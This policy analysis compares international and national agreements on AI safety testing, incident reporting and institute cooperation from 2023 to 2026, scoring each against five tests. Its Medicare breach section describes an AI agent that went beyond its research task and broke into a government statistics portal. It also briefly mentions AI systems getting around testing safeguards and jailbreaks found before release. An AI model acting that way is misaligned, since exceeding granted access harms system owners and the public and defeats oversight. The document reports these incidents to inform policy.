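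The plan covers most of what the pacts leave out: a named danger, outside testing, incident reports and a body to enforce them. Australia didn't need an ally's agreement for any of this. Its leverage is access to its market, which is also the plan's weakness, because a developer that finds the rules too costly could withhold a model from Australian customers. Withholding it would be less attractive if other governments had similar rules, because a company can give up one medium-sized market more easily than five.

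The plan as reported gives foreign partners little role. Companies would have to notify the Australian government, but officials in London or Tokyo would not automatically receive a copy, even if the same agent had also entered British or Japanese systems. The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, has sections on cooperation with AI firms, information sharing between agencies and international approaches to regulation, but none devoted to sharing incident reports with other governments. A pact like ACITI or AUKUS would be an obvious way to arrange such sharing.

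Being a founding member of Pax Silica didn't deter Australia from proposing strict rules after an attack on its own systems. Albanese announced compulsory outside evaluation, and Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration five days later. Membership could still create pressure against regulating while the bill is before parliament.

### The five tests

| Text | Names a risk? | Promises an action? | Assigns a body? | Money or a date? | Record of delivery? |
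|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Accord, May 2023 | No | Discussions and close work on foundation models | The existing Digital Partnership | None for AI | A more specific agreement in June 2026 |
| UK–Japan Frontier Technology Partnership, June 2026 | None from AI | Yes, work on the science of evaluation | Yes, the two institutes | No | Too early |
| Downing Street Accord, November 2023 | Only in general terms | Discussions on safety and a joint summit | The two governments | None for the summit | Yes, the Seoul summit of May 2024 |
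| Japan–India texts, August 2025 | None from AI | Joint research and AI projects, but no testing | None for safety | None for safety | An AI dialogue in April 2026 |
| Japan–India texts, July 2026 | Yes, misuse of models' cyber abilities | Yes, evaluation, benchmarking and risk-testing | Yes, dialogues led by the foreign ministries | None for testing | No joint test reported |
| ACITI, November 2025 and July 2026 | Only "AI risks" | Exchange of knowledge on risks and mitigations | Yes, a working group | None for safety | No joint test reported |
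| Australia's domestic plan, November 2026 | Yes, including misaligned behaviour | Yes, outside evaluation and incident reports | Yes, a new regulator | Penalties, not yet set | Not yet law |

The agreements of June and July 2026 contain AI safety commitments. Japan and India identified a danger and promised to test for risks, but they left the work to diplomats, who will have to find someone able to do it. Britain and Japan chose the right bodies but did not tell them what to look for. The Downing Street Accord has the best record of delivery among the pacts, but it falls short of the definition because holding a summit does not count as testing. None of these governments set a date for evaluating anything.

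## Agreements that name the AI safety institutes

Some governments have made agreements directly between their AI safety institutes, or have given the institutes a role in a broader agreement. Unlike the parties to most security-led pacts, these governments already have, or are setting up, a body that can test a model. The newest agreements also involve intelligence channels and defence units, so they are not a purely civilian comparison to the security-led pacts.

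### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada announced their Science of AI Safety Partnership on 20 May 2024, two months before Britain and India launched the TSI. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists temporary staff transfers, shared access to a new British computing facility, and joint research on "systemic AI safety" (protecting the parts of society that adopt AI). The British institute promises to share its allocation of priority computing time with the Canadian institute for joint research, according to the ministers' full text, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED) as *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The governments also planned to exchange information on safety standards regularly and to work towards a memorandum of understanding.

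Britain promised resources to Canada's institute while Canada was still setting it up, and the ministers expected to announce more details "over the coming months". Britain's promise weakens the explanation that the TSI left out institutes because India had none, although Canada had at least announced its plan and India had not.

BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports a later pledge in the other direction, to the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as intended. International partners, including Amazon Web Services, had committed $29 million to the project. None of the security-led pacts has a comparable record of one government funding another's AI safety research.

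The two governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. They now call it an "AI security partnership", in line with the British institute's new name, but it still covers frontier AI risks and model evaluation. The Cabinet Office announcement sets out three areas of work.

The governments "will take action" on standards. They plan to develop interoperable standards, so that a company's good practice in one country could be recognised in the other, and to choose priorities for later international work. They do not explain whether "AI security standards" would cover how a model behaves, how its owner protects it from attackers, or both.

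They "will enhance" their information-sharing arrangements, using intelligence channels for sensitive reports. They will also compare lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.

The governments "will expand" their existing technical cooperation by establishing regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. This is a firm promise, and outsiders could check it if the institutes published their meeting dates. The governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

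Britain and Canada had already said in 2024 that they would make staff exchanges and secondments easier, so it is odd that they were still exploring exchanges two years later. Perhaps few people had moved, or officials wanted a larger scheme and had not yet agreed on it. "Coordinated" evaluations may also not mean joint ones. The British institute could test a model's hacking ability while the Canadian institute tested its safeguards in French, and each could publish separately without seeing the other's raw results.

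The renewal has no budget or deadline. It does not mention the planned memorandum of understanding or the American institute, which the British and Canadian institutes had intended to work with in 2024.

### Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports

In the renewal, the UK and Canada plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" on AI. The Five Eyes are these two countries, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. The UK and Canada had already used the group's cyber security partnership in June 2026 to call on organisations to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI.

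These channels are attractive because they already have secure systems, staff with security clearances and rules on who may see what. Suppose the British institute finds a set of prompts that gets a new model to plan an attack on a power grid. It could tell Canadian colleagues in an ordinary meeting that the model's safeguards fail in long conversations. But it would have good reason to send the prompts themselves through a secure channel, because anyone who obtained them could get the model to plan such an attack.

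The Canadian institute has publicly defended a similar division. It argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but hold back details such as data sets on biological weapons or cyber-attacks, and insights into jailbreaks. AISI, the British institute, summarises the Canadian piece in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Thurnherr's proposal to reserve the most sensitive findings for particular trusted allies follows the same logic.

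This is the clearest published case of governments planning to use a security channel for AI risk information alongside exchanges between institutes. But they have not said what counts as a sensitive report or whether the other three Five Eyes members would receive it. Japan, South Korea and India are not members, so the arrangement gives them no access.

### Agreements with Australia, Norway and the United States

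Ministers also signed Britain's memorandum with Australia before the Australian institute was ready; Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described it at the time as "currently being established". The two sides aim to share information on new capabilities and risks, exchange good practice in testing, and do joint research on measuring and managing risks. "Aim to" is a weaker commitment than "will", and the summary does not name a first project.

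The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, covers both safety and defence. One item covers cooperation between Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI on developing, testing and using military AI. Under the next item, the British institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice on security, testing and evaluation, involving the two countries' cyber security agencies on cybersecurity matters.

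The same British taskforce is a partner in the UK–US defence arrangement that Burnham announced in September, but the institute has no stated role in it. The Norwegian statement shows that officials can include an institute in an agreement of this kind without much difficulty. However, the ministers committed only to "explore" all this, and specified that the text creates no legal rights or obligations.

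Britain's firmest agreement on testing is an older one with the United States. The two countries agreed a memorandum on 1 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). AISI announced at the time that the institutes would test advanced models jointly, transfer staff, and share research and access to models. Sharing access goes further than exchanging reports because each institute can check the other's results itself.

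The Trump administration kept institutes in some of its agreements. In autumn 2025, it signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These are broad statements of intent that also cover subjects such as quantum technology. In each, the governments planned for the partner's institute to work with its American counterpart, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on measuring models and understanding the most advanced capabilities.

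The United States suspended the British deal that December during a wider trade dispute. The deal still seemed unsettled in February 2026, when Lord Rook, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the AI minister, Narayan, about rumours that Britain's eagerness to "progress a tech prosperity deal" was weakening its ties with other countries on AI. Narayan replied that the United States was a key ally but that Britain was also working with many other countries. He gave no update on the deal.

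The suspension shows that when institutes are included in a large economic agreement, a dispute over something else can stop the whole agreement. British and American evaluators may have kept working together anyway, because their 2024 memorandum did not depend on the later agreement.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they set up in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

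After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation and adds that Britain became the network's coordinator. Like the British institute, the network dropped "safety" from its name, but it replaced the word with "measurement" and related terms rather than "security".

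The network has run at least three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, members tested a model and recorded settings such as the maximum length of its answers. These settings can change the result because a laboratory that cuts off answers after two hundred words, rather than a thousand, may mark the model wrong before it has finished its reasoning. Singapore AISI reports that members also ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and the British institute's Inspect, to find out how the tools could work together.

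The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two models with published weights in ten languages, including Telugu. They found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

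The same three countries led the third exercise, on AI agents, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The network published the results in July 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

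The institutes designed these exercises to improve testing, not to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release. AISI says the agent tests aim to advance the science and build common good practice. A government could not learn from the network whether a model due next month could help someone attack a hospital, but it would get better methods for testing the model and results that other institutes could compare with their own.

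The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises include the other nine members but not the American institute. The second exercise took place within weeks of President Trump's return to office. The United States remained a member, and its officials may have contributed in other ways, but the network has shown it can test models without them.

In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance, written for independent evaluators, covers how to set a clear objective, choose suitable benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The Singaporean institute published a companion piece on testing whole systems rather than just the models inside them. A French companion piece recommends that evaluators with little time or money begin by asking what decision their work will inform. The members plan to focus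 on agents next.

### India and the network

India is not on the membership list that the British institute published in 2026. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined the ministerial statement but not the narrower agreement on safety science. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants in that agreement.

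India's absence from the statement's supporters did not rule out membership of the network. Kenya was not a supporter either but is a member, while Germany and Italy supported the statement and are not members. A member does not need a finished institute, since Australia joined in 2024 and was still setting up its own in 2026. That India's institute is unfinished is therefore not enough to explain why India is outside the network. India may have preferred to stay out, or the members may not have invited it.

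techUK (2026), writing from the New Delhi summit, listed Britain's coordination of the institutes and India's plan for its own institute as evidence that both countries had committed to international cooperation on AI safety. It reported no link between the two. Narayan's evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, given just after that summit, helps explain what the governments discussed instead. The minister said they had held "very fruitful conversations" about child safety and violence against women and girls.

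Narayan welcomed this as a move away from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards harms that people experience now. Those harms are serious, and governments can work on them without privileged access to a frontier model. But if the two institutes build their agenda around them, they have less reason to test jointly for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. India could more easily start with the network's language tests, which already include Telugu.

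### Access before release and the American cut-off

A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the British institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government used tests of the models to identify risks in advance and, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, advised British companies and regulators on precautions.

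Neither model was available by the time of the debate. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended both for several weeks to comply with American export controls. One peer told the House that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off access for people who were not US citizens. Another understood that the US government had acted on a security flaw and that American companies had lost access too. The minister confirmed only that the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

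The British institute tested the models before their release, and the suspension came afterwards, so this episode doesn't show that the institute lost its early access. The minister didn't say whether the institute could still use the models during the suspension. But the institute gets its access from companies that must obey American law, and an order that can remove a product from every customer could presumably cover foreign evaluators as well.

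A peer asked for an assurance that the institute could work closely with its American counterparts. The minister answered that Britain was "in touch with the US Government" and monitoring the situation, and later declined to discuss American export decisions. This was a weak answer, given that the government has a memorandum on joint testing and shared access. British and American evaluators may have spoken every day that week, but the minister did not cite any right to be consulted or to see the evidence behind the order.

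In the same debate, a peer pointed to a limit on the institute's power at home. The peer said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before release, including one that gave instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. When asked to give the institute legal power to delay or block a release, the minister defended regulation by each sector's existing regulators. Although Britain learned about the risks early, the United States decided whether anyone could use the models.

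### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which proposed making tests before release compulsory. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. They were responding to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems.

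*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. Its signatories also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

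These are demands on others as much as promises by the signatories. A company could ignore the first of them unless a government made it law, as Australia plans to do. The Call had some effect on later diplomacy. Finland's transport and communications minister said a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call at its launch. The UK, the United States, India, Japan and South Korea did not, though it remains open for signature. Wingate (2026) reported the next day, in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, that Burnham was under pressure to join. Britain's absence is surprising because its institute already does the kind of testing the Call would require.

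Britain signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with Canada, Japan, six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text published by Government.nl has some of the firmest wording on evaluation in any of these agreements. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The risks they name are misuse for cyber-attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. They also recognise that the institutes' network can help make methods and results comparable.

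The signatories make weaker commitments on incidents. They commit to information sharing and early warning, but only recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration has no budget or deadline, and each signatory can decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

The members of these groups differ considerably from the ten governments that signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration six days after the Paris text.

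| Country | Institutes' network | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | No | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | No | Yes |

India is the only one of the seven that belongs to none of the three safety groupings. Australia, Japan and the UK each signed the San Francisco Declaration and one of the two safety texts, so their governments evidently saw no conflict between the two.

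By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham was making demands close to those in the Call. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, a danger that Narayan had treated as remote in February. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek during its G20 presidency. They include human control, prompt reporting of incidents, and checks by independent experts. The government also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, but did not say how much would go to testing.

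Burnham also promised to open the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. If this means help running tests, India could benefit without first joining the network or building a large laboratory.

### The five tests

| Text or activity | Names a risk? | Promises an action? | Assigns a body? | Money or a date? | Record of delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada partnership, May 2024 | Only AI risk in general | Yes, shared computing, secondments and research | Yes, the institutes | No | Canada's $1 million pledge to a British-led project |
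| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | Frontier AI risks, in general terms | Yes, regular exchanges; coordinated evaluations only explored | Yes, the institutes | No | Too early |
| UK–Australia memorandum, 2026 | Only in general terms | Information sharing and joint research, as aims | Yes, the institutes | No | None reported |
| UK–Norway statement, November 2026 | Only in general terms | Exploration only | Yes, institutes and defence units | No | Too early |
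| Network's joint exercises, 2024–25 | Yes, including fraud, data leaks and cyber-attacks | Yes, joint tests | Yes, the members' institutes and offices | Three rounds in nine months | Yes, published results |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes, including evasion of test safeguards | Demands on companies and governments | No, only a possible new institution | No | A UN summit took it up |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Yes, misuse and loss of control | Yes, publication of non-sensitive findings | The network, in a supporting role | No | Too early |

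The bilateral agreements are better than most security-led pacts at assigning a responsible body but, like those pacts, they rarely name a specific risk, a sum of money or a deadline. The network has the best public record of joint testing. Its members ran their first exercise in the month they founded it and published what they learned about testing methods.

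## Whether the security channel explains the differences

The table applies the five tests to the main agreements. It counts only provisions on AI safety, so money for telecoms or a body that speeds up adoption does not count as a "yes". Where a partnership has produced several texts, each score is the highest that any of them received. "Partly" means that the wording is weak, the risk is described vaguely or the commitment has not been fully delivered.

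| Agreement | Run by | Names a risk? | Promises an action? | Assigns a body? | Money or a date? | Record of delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–India TSI, 2024–26 | National security advisers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| US–India under Biden, 2023–25 | National security advisers | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| US–India under Trump, 2025–26 | National security advisers and economic officials | No | No | No | No | No |
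| Quad, 2021–26 | Leaders and foreign ministers | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| AUKUS Pillar II, 2023–26 | Defence ministries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| UK–US defence AI partnership, 2026 | Defence bodies | No | No | No | No | Too early |
| Pax Silica, 2025–26 | Economic-security officials | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Too early |
| UK–Japan, 2023–26 | Leaders | No | Yes | Yes | No | Too early |
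| UK–South Korea, 2023 | Leaders | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, a summit |
| Japan–India, 2025–26 | Foreign ministries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Too early |
| Australia–Canada–India, 2025–26 | Civilian ministries | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Too early |
| UK–Canada, 2024–26 | Safety institutes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| UK–Australia, 2026 | Safety institutes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Too early |
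| UK–Norway, 2026 | Institutes and defence units | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Too early |
| Institutes' network, 2024–26 | Safety institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Leaders | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Governments and companies | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Too early |

No agreement gets an outright "yes" for money or a date, so the security channel cannot explain why governments avoid budgets and deadlines for AI safety. The difference in naming risks is also small. Five of the eleven agreements from the TSI down to Australia–Canada–India clearly name a risk, compared with three of the six from UK–Canada down.

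The gap is wider for assigning a body, which four of the eleven and four of the six do. But this comparison is partly circular. Most of the six were included because they name AI safety institutes, so they were bound to do well on this measure.

### How security officials could help, crowd out or redefine safety work

Security officials could advance AI safety work because they have secure systems for findings too dangerous to publish and the attention of heads of government. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that when India's national security adviser stopped in London after launching iCET, Rishi Sunak broke with protocol and dropped in on the meeting. Working groups on testing methods are unlikely to get that attention. Governments that already handle each other's secrets also need fewer assurances before they share test results. British and Canadian officials come closest to this view. In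 their October 2026 announcement, published by the Cabinet Office, they describe the renewed AI partnership as building on "our crucial national security partnership".

The same officials could also sideline safety, because rivalry changes what they count as success. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, told the Hudson Institute that winning the AI race required victory in innovation, market share and supply chains. An evaluation that finds a dangerous flaw does not obviously help with any of these, and it may delay a product. Helberg told a congressional committee that he had come "to speak to you about survival", as New India Abroad reported, and defined the issue as who would control the industrial foundations of AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) likewise describes a coalition built to compete with China on supply chains. An official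 with these goals has little reason to put testing on the agenda, even if, like Helberg, he is not arguing against it.

Secrecy could do further damage. If a government reports a fault in an AI system only through classified channels, independent researchers cannot check the finding, and developers in other countries cannot fix the same fault in their own systems.

A more mundane possibility is that talks on chips and minerals leave little time for AI. The UK–India pact gives some reason to doubt this. In the UK government factsheet, the AI chapter has eight undertakings, as many as telecoms and more than any of the other five fields. The drafters had room for a clause on evaluating frontier models, but instead covered trade missions, research partnerships and bias.

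Another possibility is that security officials keep working on safety but change what it means. Departments tend to take up the risks they know how to handle. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it, and calls for stronger basic security. The advice is sensible, but it treats AI mainly as something that makes attacks faster. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article on AUKUS, Gerald Mako worries that an autonomous vessel will misread a signal and escalate a confrontation before anyone can intervene. The AI Now Institute feared this kind of change when Britain renamed its safety institute, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that the renamed institute was focusing more on national security.

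The table supports this explanation better than the others. Defence ministries tested resistance to jamming, and economic-security officials wrote about theft. But civilian ministries also limit the risks they cover. The only AI risk in the UK–India pact is bias, which appears in a chapter that two technology ministries were responsible for. The choice of department seems to affect which risks a pact covers, whether or not the department deals with security.

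### Comparing pacts with the same members

The US–India texts come from the same two countries and mostly the same coordinators. The national security advisers were in charge both before and after the AI benchmarks disappeared from them, so the advisers' role alone cannot explain the change.

The advisers may still have contributed to the loss. A standards agency with its own staff and budget might have kept working on benchmarks after the leaders lost interest, whereas a coordinating office moves on to the next priority. Testing this would require a parallel US–India agreement run by a standards agency.

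In May 2024, Britain promised Canada's AI safety institute a share of its computing time. In July, under the TSI, it offered India joint challenges on bias. The officials handling the TSI's AI work were in the same department as Britain's own institute, which weakens the apparent evidence that security officials sidelined safety.

The Canadian partnership also kept its technical content as it moved closer to the security services. When the two governments renewed it in 2026, they planned to use intelligence channels and promised regular exchanges on evaluation methods. This does not prove that security officials helped, because Canada differs from India in too many other ways. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes and to the institutes' network, and it announced plans for an institute before India did.

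Two agreements do not fit the contrast between security-led pacts and the others. Japan and India signed a declaration on economic security in which they promised to test models, and they left the work to their foreign ministries. Australia, Canada and India assigned their partnership to three civilian ministries, which promised only to exchange knowledge about unspecified risks and mitigations. If security officials were the main obstacle, the second agreement should have been the firmer one.

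In May 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues counted only two Indian technology partnerships led by the national security advisers, one with the United States and one with Britain. These are also the only adviser-led partnerships in the table. Because India is a party to both, comparing these texts cannot show whether the two partnerships' weaknesses come from the advisers, from India's preferences or from the combination. A similar pact between, say, Britain and South Korea would help to separate these causes.

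### Other explanations

#### The change of US administration

Donald Trump's return to office changed the tone of American agreements, and it probably explains much of the Quad's turn towards access and adoption. It cannot explain why the US–India benchmarks had already disappeared under Joe Biden, or why Britain and India promised so little without American involvement.

The Trump administration's technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea included cooperation between testing institutes. American officials were evidently willing to put evaluation into an agreement about growth, so their opposition to global governance is not enough to explain the Indian text.

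#### India's priorities

India is a party to most of the weakest agreements in the table, and it stayed out of the institutes' network, the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. Its officials have talked far more about processors, public services and dependable access to American models than about AI safety. Those priorities fit what India's pacts contain.

India agreed to collaborate with Japan on evaluation and risk-testing in July 2026, so it does not object to testing in principle. India may have changed its mind as models became better at hacking, or Japan may have been the first partner to ask. The published texts don't show which explanation is right, because they don't record who proposed or struck out a clause. Negotiating drafts would be much better evidence.

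#### Technical capacity

A government without trained evaluators has less to offer a partner, which helps explain why India had no institute-to-institute agreement in 2024. But Britain signed agreements with Canada and Australia while both were still setting up their institutes, so a credible plan for an institute was apparently enough.

Limited capacity explains slow delivery better than it explains missing promises, because testing takes far more people and computers than making a promise does. Even well-resourced countries face shortages. Mako warns that Australia may lack the AI assurance specialists it needs to expand its role in AUKUS, although assurance work could give it practical influence over how the partners design and check their systems.

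#### Safety work in another forum

Governments may leave safety out of a security pact because they deal with it elsewhere. Australia deliberately separates the two, and the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) "remains distinct" from the arrangements for AI in defence, intelligence, national security and law enforcement. The government's *Keep Australians safe* tasks the AI Safety Institute with monitoring, testing and sharing information on emerging capabilities and risks. There is therefore little reason to look for Australia's civilian testing in an AUKUS statement.

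Canada also works through several forums. According to the Cabinet Office, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety in September 2026, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control three days later.

techUK's *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative* mentions a smaller forum, the first two UK–India Responsible AI Working Groups, in which techUK took part. Officials may have discussed assurance or testing there, but Britain and India have published no agreements between institutes or joint tests, both of which Australia's separate forums have produced. The explanation that safety work happens in separate forums therefore fits India poorly, though it works well for Australia, Canada, Britain and Japan, which all take part in the institutes' network.

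India's priorities and the use of separate forums therefore explain more of the differences than the security channel does. Security officials' influence is easier to see in which risks governments choose to address than in whether they make a commitment at all.

### Which pact would have helped after the Medicare breach?

The OpenAI breach that led Australia to plan mandatory safeguards shows what the pacts would have meant in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal run, without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal, which the government agency Services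 Australia runs, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it occurred, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia had set up for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

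A useful pact could have required someone to notify Australia, hand over evidence of what the agent had done, or help repair the portal. The published texts of Australia's pacts required none of these.

AUKUS Pillar II covers military technology, and its partners have not published any requirement to report incidents in civilian systems. The Quad's ministers promised in May to help partners counter terrorists who use emerging technologies, which has little to do with a company's AI agent doing a research task.

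Pax Silica came slightly closer. In its founding declaration (Government of Lithuania copy), members "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access". The agent's access was certainly undue, although a statistics portal may not count as critical infrastructure. Even if it does, this wording doesn't require a government to contact another member.

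Australia's agreements with the Canadian and British institutes were better suited to the subject. Britain and Australia aimed to share information on new capabilities and risks, and a model that breaks into a government website is a good example of both. But the published summary of their agreement includes no duty to report incidents, and neither the British nor the Canadian agreement bound the United States or OpenAI.

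The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their warning about AI on 22 June, three days after the breach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) called their partnership "deep and transparent". Even agencies that are completely open with each other can have nothing to report if the company hasn't told them about the incident or hasn't noticed it yet.

Later agreements would have changed little. The Call for Control asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, but Australia signed it after the breach had come to light. The San Francisco Declaration of November affirms that each participant's security "is strengthened by the vigilance of all", according to Times of Oman. It also recognises that exposed data can harm essential services, but the published accounts mention no duty to notify anyone.

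All these agreements have the same gap, because they were between governments and OpenAI had the information. A clause requiring allies to warn each other would have helped only if OpenAI had told the US government. If American law had given OpenAI three days to report after 12 August, and a pact had given Washington one more day to pass the report on, Australia would have known by 16 August, 25 days before the email arrived. The 54 days before that depended on how closely OpenAI monitored its own agents, which a duty to notify would not have changed.

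The breach is also some evidence that a security approach can miss safety problems. The agent had gone beyond its task without a hostile user directing it. A rapid review by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found that incident procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. A procedure that starts with the search for an attacker and a motive could easily lead officials to treat such a case as an ordinary software flaw.

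But on the civilian side, the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach no sooner than the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and both depended on one agency to tell them. Besides a deadline, a pact would have needed to specify a staffed contact point with instructions to alert both bodies.

In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help Australia work out how to detect, report and deal with AI cyber incidents, "whether malicious or unintentional". That wording covers the case the existing procedures had missed. The rapid review went further and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits, including for misaligned behaviour.

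Australia's response to the Medicare breach shows how political attention can advance safety work. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the ministers for defence and for cybersecurity joined Anthony Albanese in presenting the government's plans, under which the civilian AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments of AI models. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that neglect reasonable precautions and whose models then cause harm. Security ministers therefore helped to strengthen a safety institute in response to a domestic breach, without needing a pact. The head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralson, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing.

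### What silence can show

Governments may share more than they publish. How far silence should count against a pact depends on how likely its members would be to announce any sharing. Let *p* be the estimated chance, before reading the text, that the members share AI test results, and let *m* be the chance that they would mention it publicly if they did. After finding no mention, the chance that they share results is:

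*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p*, the prior probability of sharing, is 50% for both civilian institutes and defence ministries. If institutes would announce their sharing 80% of the time, silence lowers the estimate to about 17%. If ministries would announce theirs only 20% of the time, silence lowers it to about 44%. These figures are invented, but they show why silence should count as strong evidence against sharing under an institutes' agreement and only weak evidence against it under a defence pact.

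For security officials, *m* is probably higher than 20% when it refers to disclosing whether any sharing takes place. The AUKUS partners announced that they had exchanged AI models in flight but kept their detection rates secret. Britain and Canada announced that they would use Five Eyes channels but did not describe the reports they would send. Security officials often like to publicise cooperation as long as they can withhold the results. The complete silence about testing in the UK–India and US–India pacts is therefore reasonable evidence that little has taken place. Outsiders can infer almost nothing, however, about how well the AUKUS systems performed from the lack of published scores.

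The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach through a public inbox. If Australia had a secret arrangement for notice of such incidents, the government did not learn of this one that way. But the company involved may not have told any government, and the case can't rule out private exchanges of test methods or warnings on other subjects. Information Age reported that the government had afterwards released the review's 18 recommendations but not its full report, and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

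Governments could reduce this uncertainty without revealing anything useful to an attacker by publishing how many evaluations they exchanged each year, which bodies took part and how quickly they passed on incident reports. Even a count alone would let outsiders distinguish a pact whose members had exchanged twelve evaluations from one whose members had never exchanged any.
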